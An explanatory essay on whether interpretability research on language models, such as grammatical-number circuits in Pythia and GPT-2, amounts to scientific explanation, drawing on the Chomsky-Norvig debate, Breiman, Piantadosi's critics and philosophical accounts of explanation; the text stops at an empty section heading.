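# Can interpretability turn statistical language models into scientific explanations?

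## Background: language models, interpretability and three things to explain

A language model is a computer system that learns from text to give a probability to each word that might come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model represents internally and how it computes its outputs. If researchers could say in detail how a model arrives at its next word, would that be a scientific explanation? If so, would it explain the model, the human language in its training text, or the world that text describes?

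The three things are easy to confuse because one sentence can involve all of them. A good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". English speakers also say "are" there, and the sentence is about some keys.

### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example phrase "So long and thanks for". Given those words, a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the model again. The units are actually tokens, which are whole words for common words and pieces of words for rare ones.

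The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections in a neural network. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training sets these numbers automatically. Researchers start with random parameters and have the network predict the next word of a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

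A model must learn more than spelling to predict text well. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that can finish "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that can name the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned a fact about literary history. Companies usually train their models further on instructions paired with suitable responses, but the models in the grammar experiments below were trained only to predict text. They are OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and the Pythia family, which researchers built as an open resource for this kind of study. Both are far smaller than today's commercial systems.

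### Layers, attention and activations

Almost all of these systems are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Activations depend on the input, whereas parameters stay fixed after training. Pythia-1b, with roughly a billion parameters, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token.

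Each layer adds something to the list it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, set out the step in a form that simplifies to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") comes from a block of simple units, or neurons, that works on each position separately. The attention term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

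When the model has to supply the verb after "the keys to the cabinet", it is computing at the position of "cabinet", three words after the plural noun. Attention is the only route from one position to another. So if "are" gets the highest probability because of "keys", one attention head, or several in sequence, must have carried the information from "keys" to "cabinet". The architecture doesn't determine which heads carried it or in what form.

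### Surprisal

Researchers often work with a transformed probability called surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context:

$$S(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2, and each extra bit halves the probability. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 1/8 and "is" a probability of 1/32. Then "are" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "is" has 5, a gap of 2 bits, so "are" is four times as likely. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up their surprisals, as in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of people reading Chinese.

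The same addition works for whole sentences, so a sentence's total surprisal depends on how rare its words are as well as on its grammar. A model that knows English therefore won't always assign a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, and checking whether it does is a poor test of its grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2. The word salad "Snails died the old" has a probability of about $2^{-49}$, or 49 bits of surprisal, while the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" has 55 bits because its words are rarer.

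### What a minimal pair tests

Experimenters use minimal pairs to separate the effect of grammar from other influences on probability. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ at a single point, so that one is grammatical and the other is not. The experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives at that point. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" have the same words before the verb, so the topic and the rarity of the nouns can't account for a difference between the two probabilities. A model "prefers" one verb only in the sense that it gives that verb the higher probability.

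Subject-verb agreement suits such a test because the verb has to match the head of the subject phrase ("keys") and not the nearest noun ("cabinet"), as *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains. A transformer has no built-in notion of a subject phrase, and a model can't pass by counting short word sequences. A model that uses only the last three words has the same input, "to the cabinet", whether the earlier noun was "key" or "keys".

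There is still a cheap way to look competent. "Is" may simply be the more frequent word, and a model that always preferred it would be right on half the items. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore included all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns. A stricter version of the test gives credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right:

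$$p(\text{is} \mid \text{The key} \ldots) > p(\text{are} \mid \text{The key} \ldots)$$
$$p(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys} \ldots) < p(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys} \ldots)$$

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, applied this criterion to eleven Pythia models at successive points in training. After 512 training steps, the models favored the singular verb whatever the subject, and all scored below 2%. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%.

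GPT-2 also does well, but unevenly. In results that Futrell and Mahowald present, it preferred the right verb every time the subject was plural and 79% of the time when the subject was singular. Human accuracy on the task is 85%.

### Why passing the test leaves the "how" open

A model could get "The keys to the cabinet are" right by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence, which is not the rule of English. Other test sentences can reveal this shortcut. Marvin and Linzen's set includes sentences in which "smiles" must agree with "officer" although "bankers" comes earlier. But each new sentence type rules out one shortcut, and there is no list of all the shortcuts a network might find.

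Controlling the training text gives stronger evidence. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where subject and verb were always adjacent. The text contained no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", yet the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" in that sentence. They could not have copied this from memory. But the result only describes the models' outputs, and networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside.

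The Pythia models show how much a model can change internally while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Pythia-1b scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, so its choice of verbs seemed to change little in between. But Yao and colleagues found that two attention heads in the last layer at first carried nearly all the information about number, and that by step 18,000 a different head, two layers earlier, had become the most important.

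Interpretability is meant to fill this gap. Researchers can record every parameter and activation, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." They need a way to find what matters. One method is observation, in which they train a probe, a small separate model, to read a property such as "plural" from the activations. Another is intervention, in which they change an activation while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

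Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, intervened on Pythia-70m, a very small model in the Pythia family. When they removed the components of the activations that represented "plural" at the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs. They also found that only some of the components that mark plural nouns affect the verb, so observing such a component is not enough to show that the model uses it to choose the verb.

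### Three targets of explanation

An explanation of why the model prefers "are" has to name the parts of that particular network that produce the preference. Yao and colleagues do this for the fully trained Pythia-1b by identifying a circuit, a small set of components that together account for most of it. Ten neurons at the subject noun respond to plurals and strengthen the signal, one attention head carries it to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms. When the team replaced the activations of these parts with average values, the model's preference for the right verb shrank by 78%. They say that other components also carry some of the signal.

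A grammarian explains the choice between "is" and "are" with a rule about the head of the subject phrase. A psychologist wants to know what happens in a speaker's mind, and much of the evidence comes from mistakes. Bock and Miller found in 1991 that speakers often continue "the key to the cabinets" with "are", and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) starts from this finding. Psychologists disagree about the cause. On one account, which *Gender Agreement Attraction in Greek Comprehension* reviews, the plural of "cabinets" wrongly spreads to the whole subject phrase, so the speaker's representation of the subject is faulty. On the other, the representation is correct, but the verb triggers a memory search for a matching noun, and the search sometimes retrieves "cabinets". *The Reading Signatures of Agreement Attraction* explains how to tell the two accounts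 apart. If the memory search is at fault, a plural distractor like "cabinets" should make the wrong verb easier to read but make little difference when the verb is right. If the representation is faulty, the distractor should affect both cases, because a reader who has taken "the key to the cabinets" as plural should find "are" easier and "is" harder.

Researchers time readers to settle whether people retrieve a verb's subject from memory. The circuit in Pythia-1b does not settle this, because people have no attention heads, and Solinsky and Pakhomov think models almost certainly process language in a completely different way from the brain. Showing that the model makes the same mistakes as people would not help much. Models do tend to make agreement errors in constructions that people also find hard, but *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may be relying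 on specific patterns or surface cues rather than a general rule. Likewise, proof that people retrieve the subject from memory would not tell researchers which head in Pythia-1b to examine.

Surprisal seems to connect the two. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal, and according to *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), researchers testing it use language models as proxies for the probabilities in a reader's head. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) makes explicit, the theory concerns what a reader's mind achieves and is neutral about how. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) show why that neutrality matters in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, which compares models on sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and a small Pythia model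 correlated at 0.92, so the two were nearly interchangeable as predictors, but their probabilities developed differently across layers. In Pythia the probability of a likely completion rose gradually, while in GPT-2 it changed sharply at the last step. If both models fit the human data about equally well, the fit cannot show which process people use, if either. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) still expect models to supply strong hypotheses about the brain, which is a more modest goal than explaining it.

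The remaining thing to explain is the world that the data describe. A complete account of how a model handles grammatical number would not show whether there are any keys, where they are, or even how many things there are, because one pair of scissors takes "are". Other predictions, such as the square root of 4, do depend on facts, but only through what people wrote. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors with male pronouns. Even if interpretability traced that association completely through the network, the finding would be about the model, and perhaps its training text, and we would still have to count professors to learn how many are men.

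Models trained on measurements raise the same problem more simply. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about what it predicts. In the paper's example, a simple equation predicts the mathematics grades of students in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese. Its slope is 0.77, so one more point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics, and a researcher can read that number directly as a claim about students. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in it represents anything about a student. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a researcher can still learn about students by querying the network as a whole, with methods designed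 for the purpose. Without further assumptions, though, the results are associations and would not show that extra Portuguese lessons raise anyone's mathematics grade.

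## Chomsky and Norvig on prediction and explanation

People argued about whether statistical prediction can explain anything long before ChatGPT. Later writers keep returning to an exchange in 2011 at Brains, Minds, and Machines, a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. The psychologist Steven Pinker observed that AI and cognitive science were relying more and more on probabilities learned from huge amounts of data, and invited Noam Chomsky to comment. Chomsky founded generative linguistics, which describes a language by the rules that produce its sentences and makes little use of probability.

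### Bees, leaves and unanalyzed data

In the transcript, Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky approves of work that combines statistics with known properties of language. His example is how children find the words in a stream of speech. In the 1950s he had assumed that a learner could find word boundaries by looking for drops in predictability, since the next sound is easier to guess inside a word than at its end. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead. The method finds words much better if the learner also assumes that every word has a peak of pitch or stress.

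Chomsky objected to research that applies statistics to language without regard for its structure. He said such work succeeds only at "approximating unanalyzed data", a notion of success he thought was new in the history of science. He imagined researchers who study bees by filming swarms and analyzing the tapes. They would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, and more tape would improve their predictions. The bee scientists wouldn't care, he said, because they aren't trying to predict swarms. They run complicated experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave an odor trail. He made the same point about physics. Someone who filmed leaves blowing outside his window could predict what would happen next better than the physics department could, but physicists study idealized cases such as balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist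 in nature.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. With enough recordings, statistics can predict a phenomenon better than the science of that phenomenon does.
2. Scientists don't count this as success, because they are looking for the principles behind the phenomenon.
3. Statistical models of language that ignore its structure achieve only this kind of prediction.

It follows that such models have not succeeded as science. The first premise is a plausible guess. Later models cast doubt on the third, because a network may come to represent structure that nobody built into it.

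The linguist Mark Liberman disputed the second premise in the Language Log blog post *Straw men and Bee Science*. He thought Chomsky had combined an argument about the goals of science with one about its methods. Liberman agreed that the main goal is explanation, but not that scientists reach it by avoiding large records of things in their natural state. The history of bee research supports him. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for work on bee communication, took up the subject because a distinguished scientist had "proved" in the laboratory that bees were color-blind. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer logged 25 days in the life of a single bee. In 2005 a team managed to track the flights of 17 bees by gluing radar transponders to them, and Liberman suspected the team would have been very glad to track thousands. A reader commented that Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion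 from Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, and that Newton explained them only later.

So massive data can lead to explanation. That leaves Chomsky's point about goals standing, because Brahe's tables didn't explain the orbits either.

### Norvig's reply

The longest answer to Chomsky came from Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig reads Chomsky as making five claims and answers each of them:

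1. Engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig replies that a working system is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model.
2. Modeling linguistic facts accurately is butterfly collecting, and only the underlying principles matter. Norvig replies that science needs both facts and theories and has spent most of its time on the facts.
3. Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight. Norvig grants that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time. But people can learn from a model's properties, such as where it succeeds and fails and how well it learns from a given amount of data.
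4. Statistical models simulate language in the wrong way, because speakers turn a meaning into a tree structure and the tree into words, without any probabilities. Norvig replies that this considers only the speaker. A listener receives a noisy signal and has to work out what the speaker most likely meant.
5. Statistical models provably can't learn language, so language must be innate. Norvig replies that the proof in question, by E. M. Gold in 1967, concerns a task quite unlike a child's, and that J. J. Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can acquire probabilistic grammars from examples.

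Norvig also tested Chomsky's claim that counting accurate modeling as success is new. He looked through the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about accurate modeling than insight, though he warned that he might be biased. The survey doesn't really answer Chomsky's objection. The one abstract Norvig quotes reports a new electrode for organic light-emitting diodes, which its makers matched to the energy levels of the light-emitting material. They measured how well a device worked, but they also had an idea of why it should work, which Chomsky found missing in the bee tapes.

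### Handshakes and spelling

Norvig's best examples concern what insight adds to a correct prediction. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other. How many handshakes is that for $n$ justices? One answer is that each of them shakes $n-1$ hands, which counts every handshake twice, so the total is

$$h = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Another is to rank the justices by seniority and count, for each one, only the handshakes with more junior colleagues, which gives $h = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(i-1)$. Or one can look the answer up:

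| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

For a court of up to nine, all three methods give the same number. Norvig concludes that they are the same theory, and that anyone who prefers a formula must have some other reason. One good reason is that the formula would give 45 if Congress added a tenth justice, while the table ends at nine justices. Another is that the reasoning behind the formula helps with related problems, such as counting the handshakes after a hockey game, where players shake hands only with the other team.

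Chomsky could accept all of this and say that a statistical model is like the table. That isn't quite right for a large language model, which gives usable probabilities for sentences that were not in its training data, just as the formula works for the tenth justice. But nobody can read off a rule from the model that would explain those probabilities.

The other example is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". Norvig counted letter sequences in a trillion words of English. The chance that a word contains "ie" was 0.0177, and for "ei" it was 0.0046. The bare rule "I before E" is therefore right in a fraction

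$$\frac{0.0177}{0.0177+0.0046} \approx 0.79$$

of cases. The longer rule is right when "cei" occurs (0.0005) or when "ie" follows anything but a C (0.0163, which the essay misprints as 0.163 in its list of figures), so its accuracy is

$$\frac{0.0005+0.0163}{0.0223} \approx 0.75$$

Adding "except after c" makes the spelling rule "i before e" less accurate. "Science", "society", "ancient" and "species" all break the exception, and "cie" is nearly three times as common as "cei".

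In this case, counting worked better than received wisdom. But Norvig adds that a bigger statistical model, one that included the probability of every four-letter sequence, might be ten times more accurate and still give no concise insight into how spelling works. He thinks a model would have to represent sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from to do that. So he and Chomsky agree that a model can be accurate without providing insight. They disagree about whether this is because the model is statistical. Norvig has a good counterexample in the ideal gas law, $P = NkT/V$, which ignores the motions of individual molecules and summarizes them statistically. The law isn't exactly true of any gas, but it gives physicists both good predictions and an understanding they could not get by following the molecules.

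### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig took his title and much of his analysis from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and divides statisticians into two cultures by how they model it. Data modelers assume the box contains something fairly simple, such as a linear equation, and use data to estimate its parameters. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group. Algorithmic modelers treat the contents as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outputs well, such as a neural network. Norvig thinks Chomsky disliked algorithmic modeling in particular, because it describes what happens without explaining why.

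Breiman argued that the majority's conclusions were about their models, and held for nature only if the models resembled it. A model can fit the data well without resembling nature. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best while implying that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. Algorithmic models have the same problem. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points, he found 32 different solutions with about the same error. Someone who interpreted one of those networks would learn how it worked, but would have no reason to think nature worked the same way.

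Norvig's summary makes Breiman sound more resigned than he was. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and he gave an example with 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Guessing that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model that doctors can read, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. A regression with only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than guessing. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, was wrong 12.3% of the time. Nobody can follow all those trees, so Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and recorded how much the errors increased. This picked out variables 12 and 17, and using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. The two were so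 closely correlated that each could stand in for the other.

Here the opaque model yielded better information about the patients than the readable one, but a doctor who knows that a measurement predicts death still doesn't know what kills the patient. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalls that when he first read Breiman's paper, he thought Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from causal models of the process that generates the data. The random forest is a model of the first kind.

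### Is a language model a theory?

When Norvig wrote, statistical models of language were useful but clumsy. By early 2023, ChatGPT was writing fluent stories on request, and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi went much further than Norvig had in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that models had learned grammar by predicting text, without any of the innate principles that Chomsky's school considered necessary, and that the models were themselves theories of language.

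To explain how a trained model can be a theory, Piantadosi imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

$$F(r,\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

and fits $\alpha$ to measurements. If the best value is close to 0, the inverse-square law wins, so fitting the parameter has amounted to choosing a theory. A neural network does the same, in his view, except that it searches a vast space of theories that nobody wrote down. The difficulty is reading the result. Piantadosi shows this by rewriting the equation:

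$$F(r,\alpha) = \frac{\alpha(r-1)+1}{\log\left((e^r)^r\right)}$$

The denominator equals $r^2$, so this is the same function, but few people would recognize it as an inverse-square law. A language model is a similarly obscure formula with billions of parameters. It may be hard to see what is going on, he writes, "even though the theory is certainly in there."

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the physicist took both hypotheses from classical mechanics and used the fitting only to choose between them. They prefer a comparison with the three-body problem. Physicists have no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and neural networks have become good at predicting that motion, yet nobody proposes to replace Newton's theory with the network. They say it is a category error to look for a theory inside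 a device for approximation.

That seems too strong. Piantadosi's rewritten equation does contain an inverse-square law, which a little algebra can recover. Whether a language model's parameters also contain something so compact is an empirical question, and both Piantadosi's "certainly" and the phrase "category error" go beyond the evidence.

Kodner and colleagues also compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy and linguistics to Copernicus's. Ptolemy put the Earth at the center and described each planet as moving on an epicycle, a small circle whose center travels around a larger one. By adding and adjusting epicycles, astronomers made very accurate predictions, better than those of Copernicus's Sun-centered theory when it first appeared. Fulton (2023), in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, notes that Rawski and Baumont used the same comparison against Piantadosi: the Sun-centered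 theory "predicted worse, yet explained far more."

The Copernican case shows that the better predictor can be the worse explanation, so a model's accuracy doesn't prove its theory. It doesn't show whether the same is true in linguistics, where the theory that predicts worse may simply be wrong. Later versions of Copernicus's idea both predicted the planets' motions and explained them. If the comparison holds, linguists should expect their own theories to eventually predict as well as their rivals.

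Kodner and colleagues are more persuasive when they describe what a linguistic theory does that a model doesn't. In Minimalism, the current form of Chomsky's theory, the verb copies its number from the subject, and the subject's position in the sentence's structure determines which noun that is. This accounts for "she walks" in English and predicts that no language makes the verb agree with whatever noun comes third in the sentence. A model trained on English gives the right verb form a high probability but makes no such prediction about other languages.

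Chomsky had a similar worry about neural networks. In correspondence with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he compared them to a physical theory consisting of the words "Anything goes", which would fit every law of nature and every impossible law. Piantadosi answers that networks differ greatly in how well they learn language, even when all of them could in principle compute anything. A plain three-layer network predicts text badly, and the recurrent networks that came before transformers predicted it less well than transformers do. Each comparison tests the assumptions built into a design, and one lesson so far is that attention matters. The reply is fair, but it changes the subject from the trained model to its architecture.

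### Simplicity as a measure of explanation

The linguist Cristiano Chesi thinks the whole debate has confused trained models with their architectures. His article asking whether generative linguistics was finished drew a series of replies in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, which he sums up in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (Chesi, 2025). He compares a trained model to the grammar in an adult speaker's head, and its architecture to the inborn capacity that let the speaker acquire that grammar. Linguists would never confuse the two in a human being. If a language model expresses a theory, Chesi suggests, we should look for it in the architecture and the training.

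In their reply, Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) argue that language models and generative grammar are very different kinds of model and don't compete. *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* (Hao, 2025) attributes the crisis more to generative linguists' limited social ambitions than to any lack of rigor. Nearly all the respondents agree that simulating language is not explaining it. Chesi accepts this, but complains that linguists invoke "genuine explanation" without saying how to measure it. He also approvingly quotes Hao's remark that vagueness and idealized data can make readers feel they understand more, and so make a theory seem more powerful.

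Chesi's own measure is size, and he tests it on an example that Chomsky had used to argue that size is not the point. Take two small grammars, each with two rules:

- Grammar 1: $X \rightarrow Y\,W\,B$ and $X \rightarrow Y\,W$
- Grammar 2: $X \rightarrow B\,W\,Y$ and $X \rightarrow Y\,W$

Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 have the same number of rules and symbols. Chomsky says that only Grammar 1 explains anything, because it captures the fact that $B$ is an optional extra, like "in the library" at the end of a sentence. But the two rules of Grammar 1 start the same way, so we can combine them into the single rule $X \rightarrow Y\,W\,(B)$, which we can't do with the rules of Grammar 2. When we compress both grammars as far as possible, Chomsky's preferred grammar is shorter.

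Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, turns a similar idea against language models. On this view the best explanation $H$ of some data $D$ is the one that minimizes

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data once we can use the hypothesis to describe them. A hypothesis has to earn its length by making the data shorter to state. Handshakes show how this works. The table and the formula both leave nothing further to say about the data, so $|D:H|$ is zero for each. But the table needs a new entry for every extra justice and the formula stays the same length, so beyond a certain size of court the formula is the better explanation. That supplies the reason for preferring it that Norvig had placed outside the theory.

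For a language model, $|D:H|$ is the total surprisal of the text in bits. Training reduces this surprisal, but Katzir objects that it does nothing to reduce $|H|$. He illustrates the result with a puzzle made of strings such as "aabbbccddd", "abcd" and "aaaabccccd". Each string has as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's, but ChatGPT missed this pattern. One failure by one chatbot is weak evidence about models in general, and newer ones may well get it right, but Katzir's point about the training objective doesn't depend on this example.

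This is not a point against neural networks as such either, since Katzir cites experiments in which networks did better when their training also penalized length. However, Futrell and Mahowald say that what a large network learns depends less on hard limits than on soft preferences among the many solutions open to it. If some of those preferences favor simple solutions, then $|H|$ affects what the network learns even though the training objective does not include it.

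Katzir and Norvig also disagree about what a theory of language should describe. Norvig thinks grammaticality is a matter of degree. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but someone wrote "It quaked her bowels", and a probabilistic model can simply give that use a low probability. Katzir answers that being correct is different from being probable, as GPT-2's scores for the snails and the crustaceans also illustrate. A model outputs only probabilities, so we can't tell from its output alone whether it also represents correctness internally.

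### Two complaints that need different evidence

Critics of language models often conflate two complaints. One is that the models contain no linguistic structure, only statistics about words. The other is that even a model full of linguistic structure would not be a theory of language.

The complaint about structure goes back to Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) and was correct about the models of that time. A Markov chain chooses each word based only on a fixed number of preceding words. The sentence "I never, ever, ever fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment" needs "fiddles" instead of "fiddle" if it starts with "She". However many preceding words the chain uses, enough repetitions of "ever" will put the subject out of its range. Norvig accepts this proof but points out that it applies only to Markov chains. Other probabilistic models assign probabilities to the branches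 of a sentence tree.

Chomsky's most famous example from the same book turned out to be weaker. He observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse are not, although English speakers would have heard neither before. Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model with word categories on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical version 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books printed before 1955, which couldn't contain Chomsky's sentence, and the grammatical version was still about 10,000 times more probable.

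Futrell and Mahowald think people still conclude too much from Chomsky's old proof. They call the mistaken argument the String Statistics Strawman and set it out in four steps. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures. Language models, like Markov chains, are statistical and learn from strings of words. Chomsky showed that statistics over strings can't capture such a system. Therefore language models don't capture it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that learns from strings may still represent more than strings. Children, for example, learn from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds.

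This removes an argument that models can't have structure, but it doesn't show that they do. Good scores on grammar tests don't show it either. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of the agreement sentences in BLiMP, a widely used set of minimal pairs, the verb was right next to its subject. In the rest, the correct noun was always the first one in the sentence, so a model could get full marks by matching the verb to the first noun. Futrell and Mahowald base their claim that models represent hierarchical structure partly on careful behavioral tests, but more on experiments that read or change the network's internal states.

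Such experiments cannot answer the complaint about theories. Futrell and Mahowald are convinced that models contain rich structure, but still write that "language models do not replace linguistic theories". They think the best account of what speakers know is in the linguistics literature. Kodner and colleagues doubt that models contain such structure, and argue that even if researchers could probe them perfectly, these "prediction machines" would still explain nothing.

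### What examining the model would mean

Norvig answered the charge of incomprehensibility by saying that people can gain insight by examining a model's properties. The properties he listed, such as the model's successes and failures, can be observed from outside. Gaining insight into a present-day network also requires looking inside it. For example, the switch of attention heads in Pythia-1b was barely visible in the model's answers.

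Piantadosi calls it a nontrivial scientific program to find out how a model's internal states relate to one another and to its successful predictions. Kodner and colleagues agree that studying models' internals is a step in the right direction, but they object that the newest models belong to companies that don't let outsiders examine them. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can use open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are public. They worry instead that a sufficiently flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

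If someone extracted from a network a short, accurate account of how it makes verbs agree, that would answer Norvig's critics about the model. A linguist still could not use the account to explain why no language makes its verbs agree with the third noun, unless there were some reason to think that people and the network had arrived at the same solution. It is harder to say whether the account would be a scientific explanation even of the network, because Chomsky and Norvig argued about explanation without defining it.

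## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Philosophers of science have worked for decades on the definition that Chomsky and Norvig did without, and they still disagree. Each of the main accounts fits some cases well and runs into a well-known counterexample. The differences matter in practice, because a finding that counts as an explanation on one account can fall short on another. To see how, we can take a single claim about a language model and ask what evidence a supporter of each account would want for it:

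> The model prefers "are" because a direction in its activations carries the subject's number.

A direction is a way of reducing an activation to one number. In Pythia-1b, the activation $h$ at a given layer and position is a list of 2,048 numbers. A direction $d$ is a list of 2,048 fixed weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{2048} d_i h_i$$

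The "direction hypothesis" is that $a$ is high after a plural subject and low after a singular one, and that this is why the model gives "are" the higher probability in the first case and "is" in the second.

### Covering laws

When a mercury thermometer is dipped into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands more than the glass. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, find two kinds of statement in this explanation. Some describe the circumstances, namely that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these statements logically imply that the mercury will drop and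 then rise.

On their account, every explanation of an event is an argument of this kind, and a sound one meets four conditions. The event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include a general law without which the event would not follow. They must also be testable, and they must be true.

Explanation and prediction then have the same form and differ only in whether we learn of the event before or after we have the premises. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it to predict the event. "The car turned over because a tire blew out" is not fully adequate, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

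Hempel and Oppenheim meant their account of explanation to cover language too. Northern France has many words for "bee", while southern France has essentially one. They cite the explanation that the north inherited the Latin "apis", which wore down to a single vowel, while the south had the longer "apicula". Languages tend to lose words of one syllable. This law concerns what happens to short words over centuries, and nobody could find it by studying the activations of one network.

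Chomsky's bee tapes fail this standard, since a forecast from recordings contains no law. But the standard also accepts arguments that don't explain their conclusions. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow. We can use the laws of light to deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both arguments meet all four conditions, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 meters tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* also gives Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so Jones doesn't get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

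For the direction hypothesis, the law would be that whenever $a$ is above some threshold, the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher could support it by recording $a$ for thousands of sentences and finding no exceptions, without changing anything in the network. This requirement is too easy to meet, because $a$ might be like the shadow. Like some of the plural components that Solinsky and Pakhomov found, it could have no effect on the verb, yet if it tracked the subject's number perfectly, we could still use it to predict "are" every time.

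### Difference-making under intervention

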